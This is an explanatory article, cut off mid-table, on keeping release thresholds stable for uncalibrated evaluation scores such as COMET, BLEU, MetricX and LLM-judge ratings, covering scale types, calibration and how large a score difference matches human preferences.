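# Keeping thresholds stable on evaluation scores that have no fixed unit

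## What an uncalibrated evaluation score is

An uncalibrated evaluation score is a number that an automatic procedure gives to an AI system's output, where nobody has established what the number corresponds to outside its own scale. Unlike a weight in kilograms, a translation score of 0.83 or a language model's rating of 7 out of 10 does not mean the same thing to everyone who reads it. A reader cannot tell from it how many sentences contain a serious error, or whether a customer would accept the text. Developers still use such scores to decide whether to release a system or require a safeguard. They set a threshold, or cut-off, at which the decision changes.

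Suppose a team releases a new version of its translation system whenever the average score on a fixed test set exceeds 0.85. The latest version scores 0.86 and passes. The supplier of the metric then publishes an update. When the team uses it to rescore the same translations, the average is 0.81, so the version no longer qualifies for release.

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, ran one model of COMET, a widely used translation metric, under two versions of its software package. For the same English-to-Chinese translations, the score fell from 0.911 under the old version to 0.862 under the new one. For the same English-to-German translations, it rose from 0.796 to 0.837. The developers no longer supported the old version, so a careful team would have avoided it. Still, no single correction would have repaired both scores, and a release rule set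 at 0.80 would have rejected the German translations under the old version and accepted them under the new one.

### Three kinds of grader

A grader is any automatic procedure that gives a score or verdict to a system's output. The simplest kind is scoring code, which applies a fixed rule. If the output is a computer program, the score may be the share of tests it passes. *Using MT Metrics*, a customer guide from the translation software company Phrase, describes several such rules for translation. BLEU takes the short word sequences in a machine translation, typically one to four words long, and measures what share of them also occur in a human reference translation. It then combines the shares for the different lengths and penalises output that is too short. TER, or translation edit rate, counts the edits needed to turn the machine translation into the reference and divides by the number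 of words in the reference.

Scores such as BLEU measure how much a translation overlaps with a particular reference text, so a good translation that uses different words can score low. *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (Marie, 2022) reports a BLEU score of 60.9 for one Czech-to-English system and attributes this unusually high score to the use of two reference translations instead of one. Scoring code can therefore count overlap exactly without providing a calibrated measure of quality.

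An LLM judge is a large language model that follows written instructions, often a rubric, to grade an output or pick the better of two. Software extracts the grade from the model's reply and may average the grades from several replies. The prompt sets the range of possible grades, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, but where the grades fall within that range depends on the model and the rubric. One judge may give mostly eights and another mostly sixes to the same texts. These judges differ in severity, which is how low or high a grader scores on average.

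A learned metric, such as COMET or BLEURT, is a model trained on human ratings to predict the rating a person would give. The boundary between learned metrics and language models is not sharp. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) presents GemSpanEval, a model built from Google's Gemma 3 that lists translation errors and their severities. To turn such a list into a score, someone would still have to decide how many points to deduct for each error.

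### How a learned metric gets its scale

The scale of a learned metric begins with people. In direct assessment, the source of most training data for translation metrics, raters judge each translation on a slider from 0 to 100. Raters use the slider differently, and organisers often correct for this by standardising the ratings. As *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) explains, they use each rater's own mean and standard deviation:

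z = (x − m) / d

Here x is the raw rating, m is that rater's average and d is the spread of that rater's scores. A rating of 85 from a lenient rater who averages 75 with a spread of 10 becomes +1, and so does a rating of 70 from a strict rater who averages 50 with a spread of 20. Zero now means "average for this rater", and the scale no longer has endpoints at 0 and 100.

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, describe how a model learns to predict ratings of this general kind. It works as follows:

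1. A pretrained multilingual language model converts the source text, the machine translation and the reference translation into numerical representations of their words.
2. A pooling step combines these into one vector for each text: s for the source, h for the machine translation and r for the reference.
3. The software joins h and r with the element-by-element products of h with s and with r, and with the absolute differences between the same pairs. These extra features bring out where the texts differ in meaning.
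4. A small neural network turns the combined vector into a single number, f(s, h, r).
5. Training adjusts the model to make the mean squared error as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ (f(sᵢ, hᵢ, rᵢ) − yᵢ)²

In this formula, yᵢ is the human rating of example i and N is the number of examples. The scale of the scores comes only from the ratings. Under squared error, the best predictor f gives a translation the average rating that people would give to such a translation. If the developers replace every rating y with ay + b, where a is positive, the best predictor becomes af + b, which changes the scores but keeps the ranking of translations the same.

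Three early COMET models share the same basic design, but their scores mean different things. Rei and colleagues trained one to predict how much editing a translation needed, so a lower score was better. Another learned a score based on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method in which trained annotators mark individual errors and each error deducts points according to its severity. That score had a maximum of 100 and no lower limit, and the developers divided it by 100 and set negative values to zero. Rei, Stewart and colleagues added a third version, trained on direct assessments, for an annual competition among metrics (*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, 2020).

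Standardising per rater also ties the zero of the scale to a particular pool of systems, because a rater's average depends on which translations that rater saw. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, showed in simulations based on real data that adding very good or very bad systems can even change the human ranking of the others. The pool also affects the metric trained on it. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the top-scoring quarter of English–Chinese translations from COMET's training data, the average score on an unchanged test set fell from 0.770 to 0.751. When they removed the bottom quarter instead, it rose to 0.789.

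Developers can also choose the scale more directly. The documentation for Unbabel's *COMET* says that raw scores based on standardised ratings have no direct interpretation, and that the company has scaled scores to between 0 and 1 since 2022. It describes a score near 0 as indicating a translation no better than random chance. Zouhar and colleagues tested the 2022 model on empty translations and obtained averages between 0.335 and 0.392, depending on the language pair. Fluent sentences unrelated to the source scored between 0.334 and 0.434. The new range is easier to read, but these outputs scored well above the level that the documentation gives for random chance.

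In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained Google's model first on standardised direct assessments and then mainly on raw MQM scores, which run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25. They saw no benefit in standardising the MQM scores, because a small group of professional raters had followed a common rubric. MetricX-24 therefore produces scores from 0 to 25, where lower is better. Its successor, MetricX-25, dropped the upper limit of 25, since longer texts can accumulate more error points. It was also trained on two types of rating on a common scale, and Juraska and colleagues then converted its outputs to the scale that each part of the 2025 competition required.

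### Why the numbers are not comparable

An evaluation score means little without the name and version of its grader, as the usual ranges of a few translation metrics show. Unbabel describes scores from the 2020 COMET model as unbounded but typically between −1 and 1. In its BLEURT documentation, Google Research gives a range of roughly 0 to 1 for the recommended model, with some scores outside it, and warns that different versions yield different scores.

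| Metric | Usual range | Better score | Source of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 to 100 | Higher | Word sequences that match a reference |
| TER | 0 to 100 | Lower | Edits per hundred reference words |
| COMET, 2020 model | Typically −1 to 1 | Higher | Standardised human ratings |
| COMET, 2022 model | 0 to 1 | Higher | Human ratings, with Unbabel's scaling |
| MetricX-24 | 0 to 25 | Lower | Error points from professional raters |
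| BLEURT-20 | Roughly 0 to 1 | Higher | Human ratings |

A score of 0.85 would be respectable on the 2022 COMET model. On MetricX-24 it would be excellent, amounting to less than one minor error, and on BLEU it would mean almost no overlap with the reference.

Versions of a single metric can differ just as widely. Marie scored the same competition translations with five COMET models. The best system scored 104.9 on the 2020 model (Marie reports COMET scores multiplied by 100), but no system exceeded 15.9 on any of the four 2021 models. One 2021 model gave every Chinese-to-English system a negative score. The five models still ranked the systems very similarly, although the two that worked without a reference translation deviated more. A cut-off may therefore work on a scale without a unit if it depends only on order.

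### What calibration means

"Calibration" has several meanings in this area. In forecasting and machine learning, it usually means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated system gives each of a thousand translations an 80% chance of being acceptable, about 800 should turn out to be acceptable. The training procedure described above gives no reason to read a COMET score of 0.8 as such a probability, even though it looks like one.

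In measurement, calibration means adjusting an instrument to a unit. For example, a technician puts a one-kilogram weight on a scale and adjusts the scale until it shows one kilogram. Translation quality has no unit like the kilogram, so its scores can't be calibrated this way.

Calibration can also mean establishing a map from scores to human judgements. An evaluator might collect translations that scored about 0.83, ask professional translators to check them, and record how many contain a serious error. Repeating this along the scale produces a table or curve showing how often translations at each score contain a serious error. From here on, "calibration" means establishing such a map, and a scale is uncalibrated if nobody has done so. Some software documentation uses the word more loosely. The notes in *bleurt zh*, a copy of the BLEURT code, describe its models as "not calibrated like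 BLEU" because their scores do not stay between 0 and 1. A fixed range would not make a scale calibrated in the sense used here.

As a very rough guide for customers, Phrase suggests that a COMET score below 0.3 may indicate serious problems and that a score above 0.8 typically indicates fluent and adequate translation, but it cautions that absolute values vary considerably with language and subject. The caution seems warranted. Phrase does not specify which COMET model these figures refer to, but if it is the 2022 model, the empty translations that Zouhar and colleagues tested would all have scored above 0.3.

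Even a careful map from scores to human ratings may not hold for systems other than the one it was established on. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) plots the average human rating for each score on XCOMET, a later relative of COMET, for translations from Chinese into English. The curve for all systems together differs from the curves for individual systems, which the paper compares to a measuring stick that changes length depending on the object. The curves differ even though XCOMET was the best metric in that year's competition.

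### The standard and the number

The team in the opening example presumably wanted translations of a certain quality, for instance with meaning-changing errors in no more than two sentences in a hundred. That level of quality is the standard, and 0.85 is the score that marks it on one version of one metric.

If the metric update lowers scores for the same translations by 0.05 and the team leaves the cut-off at 0.85, it has raised the standard without deciding to. Lowering the cut-off may look like a relaxation, but it could keep the standard where it was. If an update raises scores instead, an unchanged cut-off admits worse translations than before.

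The distinction is hard to apply when nobody wrote the standard down. A team may have chosen 0.85 because its last satisfactory release scored slightly above it. The number is then the only record of what the team considered good enough, and it loses most of its meaning if the team replaces the metric without having kept the old translations.

### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold can apply to a single output. A company might send any sentence that scores below 0.70 to a human translator and publish the rest automatically. This rule needs a grader that is reliable on individual sentences, not just on average.

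A threshold can also apply to a system's average score, as in the opening example. COMET averages the sentence scores to get this figure. In one example from Unbabel's documentation, sentence scores of 0.982 and 0.960 give a system score of 0.971. Averages smooth out noise, but they can hide a small number of very bad outputs. Suppose one system scores 0.86 on every sentence, while another scores 0.92 on nine sentences out of ten and 0.32, about what COMET gives an empty translation, on the tenth. Both systems average 0.86 and pass a threshold of 0.85.

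A threshold on the share of outputs that reach a given score would separate the two systems. If the rule requires at least 95% of sentences to score above 0.70, the first system passes and the second fails. In this type of rule, only the required score depends on the metric's scale, not the required percentage. Zouhar and colleagues propose something similar as a goal for future metrics, a result that gives the percentage of segments ready for production.

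Finally, a threshold can apply to the difference between two systems. Phrase advises customers to deploy a customised system if it improves on the generic one by at least 5 BLEU points or 4 points on chrF, a related metric that compares sequences of characters, and if its COMET score does not fall significantly. Because the same grader scores both systems, its severity largely cancels out. Human evaluations can work the same way. In the campaigns that *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) describes, each rater scores equal numbers of sentences from every system, so a strict rater affects all of them alike. An update that lowered every score by 0.05 would leave such a comparison unchanged, but one that compressed the scale would shrink the difference. How large a difference must be before people notice it has to be measured separately.

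## Why a cut-off can work without a unit

A pass-or-fail rule uses very little of what a number can express. A company that publishes every machine translation scoring at least 0.70 does not need to know how much better 0.90 is than 0.80. It only needs to know which translations reach 0.70. The argument for cut-offs on scales without a unit builds on this:

1. The decision about an item depends only on the side of the cut-off on which its score falls.
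2. A monotone change of scale alters the numbers but keeps the order of all items. If the cut-off changes in the same way, every item stays on its side.
3. The decision therefore depends only on the order of the items and on the place of the cut-off in that order. It does not require a unit.

In symbols, let s be an item's score, c the cut-off and g any strictly increasing function. Then:

s ≥ c exactly when g(s) ≥ g(c)

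Suppose a metric's supplier starts reporting the square root of every score. A translation at 0.64 now gets 0.80, and one at 0.81 gets 0.90. If the company leaves its cut-off at 0.70, both pass. Moving the cut-off to 0.837, the square root of 0.70, restores the original result, in which only the second passes. This method requires the function applied to the scores to be strictly increasing. Rounding to one decimal place never reverses the order of two translations, but it gives 0.68 and 0.72 the same score, so no cut-off can separate them. Where lower scores are better, as on MetricX, an item passes if its score is at or below the cut-off, and the same argument applies.

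### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary for this comes from psychology. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded to a British scientific committee that had debated for years whether anyone can measure human sensation, and had failed to agree. He proposed that measurement comes in several forms, which differ in how far the numbers can change while the scale still serves its purpose. Besides numbers that are mere labels, like those of football players, he distinguished three types:

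| Scale type | Example | Permitted changes | What the numbers express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any strictly increasing function | Order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant | Order and the size of differences |
| Ratio | Length in metres | Multiplying by a positive constant | Order, differences and ratios |

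A scale that only ranks things can still support a useful cut-off. The Mohs hardness scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which of them scratch which. An engineer who needs a surface that quartz won't scratch can require a hardness above 7, the number for quartz, without knowing how much harder an 8 is than a 7.

Ratings, like mineral hardness scores, are probably ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not equal steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* discusses people who rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7. There is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 represents the same increase in strength of opinion as the step from 6 to 7. The same doubt applies to an LLM judge that grades from 1 to 10, and to a learned metric trained on ratings that people gave by moving a slider. Some evaluators already treat such scores as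 ordinal, as *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does with those of its LLM judge.

Measurement theorists call a statement meaningful if no permitted change of the numbers affects whether it is true. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, illustrate this with the claim that a mouse weighs more than an elephant, which is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" is not meaningful for temperatures in Celsius. It seems true if the temperature rose from 10 °C to 20 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50 and 68.

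By this definition, "this translation scores at least as high as that one" is meaningful on an ordinal scale, but "this translation scores at least 0.70" is not. Taking the square root of every score keeps the translations in the same order but raises a score of 0.64 to 0.80, which makes the second statement true of a translation that had been below 0.70. A cut-off therefore keeps its meaning if it marks a place in the order, such as the score of a particular borderline translation.

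### Averages depend on the spacing of the scale

Release rules often use a system's average score, and the argument does not extend to averages. Suppose a test set has only two items. System A scores 0.2 and 0.9 on them, and system B scores 0.5 on both. The team requires a mean of at least 0.52. It also records the pass share, here the share of items that score above 0.6. Taking square roots of all scores, and of both cut-offs, has the following effect:

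| | Original scale | After square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of system A | 0.55 | 0.698 |
| Mean of system B | 0.50 | 0.707 |
| Cut-off for the mean | 0.52 | 0.721 |
| Item-level cut-off | 0.6 | 0.775 |
| Pass share of system A | 50% | 50% |
| Pass share of system B | 0% | 0% |

On the original scale, A passes the rule for the mean and B fails. After the change, B has the higher mean and both systems fail. No other cut-off for the new mean would restore the old decisions, because B would pass any cut-off that A passes. The change does not affect the pass shares.

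The order of the means reverses because square roots stretch the lower part of the scale. On the original scale, A's lead on the second item (0.4) is larger than B's lead on the first (0.3). After taking square roots, A's lead shrinks to 0.242, while B's shrinks only to 0.260. Only a linear change, which turns every score s into a·s + b, where a is positive, is guaranteed to keep the means in the same order. A cut-off c for the mean then becomes a·c + b, and a required difference d between two systems becomes a·d.

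Rules for single outputs and for pass shares therefore work on an ordinal scale, while rules for averages, or for differences between averages, need an interval scale. The median, or middle score, also works on an ordinal scale, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same item in the middle. Ferrante and colleagues compare two wineries that each produce five bottles, scored for sweetness. Squaring the scores reverses the order of the two means but not of the two medians. With an odd number of items, requiring a median of at least 0.70 is the same as requiring more than half of the items to reach 0.70. With an even number, the median is usually taken as the midpoint of the two middle scores, which is an average. Stevens objected to this kind of interpolation on ordinal scales for the same reason.

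The spacing of a scale also determines how many good outputs make up for a bad one. The two systems described earlier both averaged 0.86, one steadily and the other with one very bad sentence in ten. If we take the square root of each score before averaging, the steady system leads by 0.927 to 0.920, because the other system's bad sentence counts for more. If we square the scores instead, the other system leads by 0.772 to 0.740. A developer who has never decided how serious a failure is will therefore be using whatever weight the grader's scale happens to give it.

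### A new grader may change the order

The argument assumes that a single increasing function turns old scores into new ones. When a supplier replaces a grader, there may be no such function. The new grader scores the texts from scratch, so it can separate two texts that used to tie, or reverse the order of two that didn't.

This can happen even if the developers change only the ratings they train a metric on. Suppose half of the raters give one translation 0.2 and the other half give it 0.9, while all raters give another translation 0.5. A metric that minimises squared error ideally predicts the average rating, so it gives the first translation 0.55 and the second 0.50. If the developers train it on the square roots of the ratings instead, the ideal predictions are 0.698 and 0.707. The two translations change places, so the change in the metric is not monotone even though the change in the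 ratings is.

LLM judges can react unexpectedly to a new range of numbers too. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the judge, the criteria and the outputs fixed and varied only the scoring range. After they converted all scores to a range of 0 to 100, 14.2% of the scores from twelve other ranges differed by more than 10 points from those given on a range of 0 to 5. If a new range only rescaled the judgements, the converted scores would have matched, apart from rounding. Some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but averages moved as well. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the average was 97.4 with the range of 0 to 5 and 89.9 with a range of 0.74 to 1.48, so a threshold of 90 would have led to opposite decisions about the same outputs.

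This objection limits the argument, but a cut-off can still work when the change of scale is not fully monotone. Two translations that both pass easily can swap ranks without affecting any decision. Decisions stay the same as long as some cut-off on the new scale separates the items as the old one did, so the team should look most closely at items near the cut-off. A rule for the pass share tolerates more reordering, since an item that newly passes can offset one that newly fails. How often real replacements change the order has to be measured.

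### Order does not show where to put the cut-off

A grader can rank outputs perfectly without showing which ones are good enough. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, imagine a worker with paralegal experience who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means acceptable. An LLM judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge puts them in the same order as the worker, but at a cut-off of 7 it accepts none of them, while the worker accepts three. Lowering the judge's cut-off to 3 would make it accept the same three, but nobody could find that cut-off without the worker's ratings.

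Lyu and Thompson also compared 33 configurations of real LLM judges with 4,501 ratings of AI-written responses to workplace tasks, made by workers who reported experience in the relevant occupation. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges accepted anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9%. The judges were far from perfect at ordering the responses, so misplaced cut-offs do not explain all of the disagreement. Still, two judges each agreed with the workers' order in just under 60% of pairs, although their average ratings were 4.4 points apart on a nine-point scale. One accepted 3.0% of the responses and the other about 90%.

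Matching the averages would not have been enough either. One judge's average rating was only 0.12 points above the workers', but the judge accepted 78.4% of the responses because its scores bunched near the cut-off. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, concludes more generally that agreement or correlation does not calibrate a numeric score or a new cut-off.

The objection is correct, but it is about where to place a cut-off. The invariance argument explains how a well-placed cut-off can remain valid when the scale changes. Choosing a cut-off takes evidence from outside the scale, such as human judgements of which outputs are acceptable.

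### What a pass share leaves out

One weakness of pass shares is that they depend on the mix of items in the test set. Suppose a system passes on 99% of easy sentences and 85% of hard ones. If half of the test sentences are easy, its pass share is 92%, and it misses a requirement of 95%. If four-fifths are easy, its pass share is 96.2%, and it meets the requirement without having improved. An average also changes with the mix of items, so the team has reason to keep the test set fixed whichever figure it uses.

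A pass share also ignores how far a score lies from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.70, a translated sentence scoring 0.69 counts the same as one scoring 0.05. Adding a second, lower cut-off can help. For example, a team could require 95% of sentences to score above 0.70 and 99.5% to score above 0.40.

The lost detail also makes changes in scores harder to detect. If scores follow a bell curve and an update shifts the whole curve slightly, a team needs about 1.6 times as many items to detect the shift from the pass share as from the mean when half of the items pass, and about 4.5 times as many when 95% pass. Scoring more items with an automatic grader is often cheap, but collecting suitable test items may not be.

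The order itself can be coarse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that LLM judges' ratings cluster near the top of the scale and often tie. When the same judge rated a response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent rating. If most outputs get an 8, moving the cut-off from 8 to 9 changes most of the decisions, and no cut-off in between would change fewer. In Lyu and Thompson's comparison, the judge that accepted 97.9% of responses gave different scores to only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had told apart. Averaging several ratings of each output breaks many ties, but the averages again depend on the spacing between grades.

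### When averaging does little harm

Many statisticians would find this caution about averages excessive. Stevens himself wrote that researchers strictly ought not to compute means on ordinal scales, but he saw no purpose in outlawing a practice that often led to fruitful results. *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics* (Norman, 2010) is often cited in defence of the practice. According to a medical education journal editorial, *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, Norman used real and simulated data to show that standard tests for comparing means work with ordinal ratings and are generally more robust than the alternatives.

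Unequal steps often make little difference to the averages. *Development of the SWB-HL*, a study of a questionnaire for older adults with hearing loss, computed the average rating of 18 questions twice, once treating the steps of the five-point scale as equal and once using a model that allows them to differ. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.92, which is close agreement, but some averages could still change rank.

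Fayers (2011), in *Alphas, betas and skewy distributions*, agrees with most of Norman's views but points out that robustness mainly means protection against false positives. If researchers ignore the shape of the data, their tests may miss many real differences. This seems relevant to LLM judges, whose scores cluster near the top.

In search engine research, Ferrante and colleagues replaced the values of common evaluation measures with evenly spaced ranks, which changed about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. Moffat (2022) rejects the replacement in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*. He argues that these measures represent how useful a list of results is to a user, so their original spacing has a meaning that even spacing would destroy. If he is right, the 25% reflects damage done by respacing the scores, not a fault in the original averages.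 His defence is harder to extend to an uncalibrated scale, where nobody has established what a step is worth.

Most of the evidence for averaging also concerns comparisons on one fixed scale. A team that always uses the same version of the same grader can learn something useful by averaging its scores. Keeping a threshold stable when the scale changes is harder, because a small change in the spacing between scores can move a system across the threshold.

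A team can check how much a comparison of two systems' averages depends on the spacing of the scale. If one system's pass share is at least as high as the other's at every item-level cut-off, its mean will be at least as high on every monotone version of the scale. Systems A and B fail this check because A has the higher pass share at a cut-off of 0.6 but B has the higher one at 0.4. A rougher method is to transform the scores in several ways and see whether the conclusion stays the same. This is in line with a suggestion by the information retrieval researcher Stephen Robertson, whom Ferrante and colleagues quote.

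## How large a difference in a translation score matters

Machine translation teams have based release decisions on automatic scores for longer than almost anyone else in AI. For many years they usually used BLEU and, by an unwritten rule, treated a gain of one or two points as a real improvement. The rule seems to have come from habit rather than from any study of what people notice.

In 2021, *To Ship or Not to Ship* compared automatic metrics with the largest collection of human judgements reported until then: 2.3 million ratings of individual sentences from 4,380 translation systems. It used a measure called pairwise accuracy, which follows the choice that a release team faces. Suppose two systems have translated the same test set. The metric prefers the system with the higher average score, and human raters have a preference too. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two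 agree:

accuracy = (pairs that the metric and the raters rank the same way) / (all pairs)

Guessing would pick the better of two systems 50% of the time. In the study, when raters saw a significant difference between two systems and BLEU preferred the wrong one, the median difference in BLEU was 1.3 points, well within the range accepted under the unwritten rule. The study advised teams to rely mainly on a pretrained metric such as COMET, to use chrF for languages that pretrained metrics do not cover, and to test differences for statistical significance.

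The study also concluded that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models and led to bad deployment decisions. Its evidence was indirect. Direct evidence would be hard to get, because teams rarely ask human raters to judge a model they dropped for its low BLEU score.

### Turning a difference into a level of agreement

A team also has to decide how large a gain in score to require. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) measured how often such a threshold accepts a gain that people do not find significant, and how often it rejects one that they do. Raising the threshold makes the first error rarer but the second more common.

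Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, worked out how often raters agree with a metric at each size of difference. Their dataset, ToShip23, is a non-public extension of the 2021 collection. It contains 6,530 pairs of systems, covering 94 languages and more than ten subject areas. By comparison, the 2023 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, supplied 871 pairs. The method has four steps:

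1. For each metric, compute the difference in score between the two systems in every pair, and sort the pairs by the size of that difference.
2. For any given difference, take the 300 pairs closest to it and count how often the raters preferred the same system as the metric.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the results, which are otherwise jagged:

   A(x) = φ₁ / (1 + exp(−φ₂ · x))

Here x is the difference in score, A(x) is the estimated accuracy, φ₁ is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and φ₂ sets how quickly it gets there. The fourth step is to read off the difference in score that corresponds to each level of agreement.

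Some of the results are as follows. CometKiwi is a relative of COMET that works without a reference translation.

| Metric | 60% agreement | 70% | 80% | 90% | 80%, on the metric's own scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | Never | 2.34 |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 | 1.63 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.73 | 0.0107 |
| COMET, 2020 model | 0.65 | 1.29 | 2.10 | 3.45 | 0.0210 |
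| COMET, 2022 model | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.0056 |
| CometKiwi, 2022 model | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.0053 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 | 0.0124 |

BLEU and chrF run from 0 to 100, but the figures for the learned metrics make sense only if the scores were first multiplied by 100, which the paper does not state. On the 2022 COMET model's own scale, an ordinary improvement could not be as large as 0.56, because Zouhar and colleagues found a gap of only about 0.50 between a real English-to-German system and a file of empty lines. The difference needed for 80% agreement on that scale is therefore 0.0056, for example a rise from 0.8500 to 0.8556. A team that confuses the two scales will either reject every new system or accept meaningless differences.

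An accuracy of 80% means that raters ranked the higher-scoring system above the other in four out of five pairs with about this difference in score. It does not mean that 80% of readers would prefer the new translations, or that the improvement is large.

The upper end of the table is rough. Before Kocmi and colleagues fitted the smooth curve, reaching 80% took a difference of about 3.5 BLEU points, well above the 2.34 in the table. Pairs with large differences are rare, so the 300 nearest pairs cover a range of 0.5 points around 3 BLEU but only 0.2 points around 1 BLEU. The researchers also call their choice of curve arbitrary.

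### Converting one point of BLEU

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, in *MT Metrics Thresholds*, provide a small program that does these conversions. For a difference of 1.00 BLEU, it returns an accuracy of 63.989%. The same result can be worked out by hand. The published differences for BLEU fit a curve with φ₁ of about 0.887 and φ₂ of about 0.95, so:

A(1) = 0.887 / (1 + exp(−0.95)) = 0.887 / 1.387 ≈ 0.64

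When a new system gains one BLEU point, raters therefore prefer it less than two times out of three. Because of the value of φ₁, the estimated agreement between BLEU and the raters stays below 88.7% however large the difference in score, so it never reaches 90%. The 5-point gain that Phrase recommends corresponds to about 88% agreement.

The program can also find the chrF difference that is as reliable as one BLEU point. Its documentation gives 0.710 in one example and 0.665 in another. The first fits the table better, because 60% requires a difference of 0.54 chrF points and 65% requires 0.76, so 64% should require about 0.71 or 0.72. For the 2022 COMET model, the equivalent difference is about 0.24 points, or 0.0024 on the model's own scale.

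### Why a p-value does not replace the threshold

Researchers often ask instead whether a difference is statistically significant. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the two systems were equally good on average. It depends heavily on the size of the test set. In a paired t-test, which compares the two systems sentence by sentence, the test statistic is:

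t = d√n / s

In the formula t = d√n/s, d is the average difference, s is the spread of the differences between sentences and n is the number of sentences. Suppose a new system leads by 0.001 on the 2022 COMET model and s is 0.05. With 1,000 sentences, t is 0.63 and the p-value is about 0.53, which is far from significant. With 10,000 sentences, t is 2 and the p-value falls just below the usual limit of 0.05. The system is no better in the larger test, and its estimated accuracy is 55% in both cases.

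Kocmi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They took three pairs of systems from WMT and drew 50 test sets at each of several sizes. As the test sets grew, the p-value fell while the average difference stayed roughly constant, although it varied more with fewer than 500 sentences. They still recommend significance tests, especially for small differences, because these can show that a lead may be due to the particular sentences in the sample. A release rule can require a difference that is both significant and large enough to matter. Neither requirement protects against a change in the mix of sentences, because adding harder ones can change the difference itself.

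### Where the conversion stops holding

The estimated accuracy of a BLEU gain depends on how the two systems are related. Over the whole dataset, a gain of 2 points matched the raters' preference about 77% of the time. The figure was about 90% when one system was an improved version of the other, and about 55%, barely better than guessing, when different teams had built them. The table may therefore be too pessimistic about BLEU for a developer comparing a new release with the old one, and it is far too optimistic for a customer choosing between two suppliers. CometKiwi's accuracy differed much less between these two cases.

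Kocmi and colleagues also checked their thresholds on 1,414 pairs from the 2022 and 2023 WMT competitions. The overall trend held, but the 2022 COMET model agreed with raters more often than the thresholds predicted, and a reference-free COMET model from 2021 agreed much less often.

A metric's reliability may also change over time. CometKiwi ranked 84.3% of the pairs from 2019 to 2021 correctly, but only 74.5% of those from 2022 and 2023. BLEU's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.3%. The researchers suggest that newer systems may be closer in quality, that the newer test sets cover more subject areas, or that a new rating procedure changed how people scored. If the only cause is that systems are closer in quality, the thresholds could still hold, because smaller differences would explain the lower accuracy. Either of the other two causes would require new thresholds. The dataset also contains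 hardly any systems based on large language models, and metrics may behave differently on those.

It is also unclear whether a gain from 20 to 21 BLEU is as reliable as one from 60 to 61, and the researchers lacked the data to test this. The table treats the two gains as equal, which implicitly assumes an interval scale.

### Why one cut-off does not suit every language

A rule that requires the same absolute score in every language is harder to defend than a rule about differences. With the current software, Zouhar and colleagues measured COMET scores of 0.862 for one system's translations from English into Chinese and 0.803 for its translations from Chinese into English. A cut-off of 0.85 would release the first and block the second, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the translations into Chinese are better.

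One reason COMET scores may differ between languages is the human ratings the model was trained on. In the WMT data, the average rating, converted to a range of 0 to 1, runs from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali. These averages depend on which systems took part and how hard the language pair is, among other things. A single COMET model trained on all of them can learn to give higher scores to some languages. Changing the training data for one language pair can also affect scores for another. Removing the lowest-rated quarter of the English–Chinese training data raised the English-to-Chinese score, and it also raised the score for an unchanged set of English-to-German translations from 0.770 to 0.783.

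Subject areas can cause the same trouble. To test this, the researchers trained a COMET model on translations labelled with the year of the competition, which stood in for subject area. They then scored one test set several times, changing only the label. The average score was 0.737 with the label 2019 and 0.749 with the label 2021, the year with the highest ratings in the training data. Changing the label, which had nothing to do with quality, moved the score by 0.012, about twice the difference that corresponds to 80% agreement on the standard 2022 model.

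How large a difference matters also depends on the writing system. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (2026) examines translations into Indian languages and traces a bias in COMET to the tokeniser, the component that splits text into pieces before the model reads it. The paper separates two faults. Matching score distributions removes one without human ratings, but no rescaling can fully repair the other, so even a well-chosen correction for each script would leave some scores misleading.

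It is safer to set a separate cut-off for each language pair, or to compare the new system with the old one within each pair. Averaging COMET scores over many pairs is risky because one unusual pair can dominate the result. Zouhar and colleagues suggest also reporting the number of language pairs on which a system wins.

### Set-up changes that look like improvements

The differences that matter on COMET are so small that a change of set-up can easily exceed them. Zouhar and colleagues measured several such changes with the 2022 model:

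| What changed | Translation direction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
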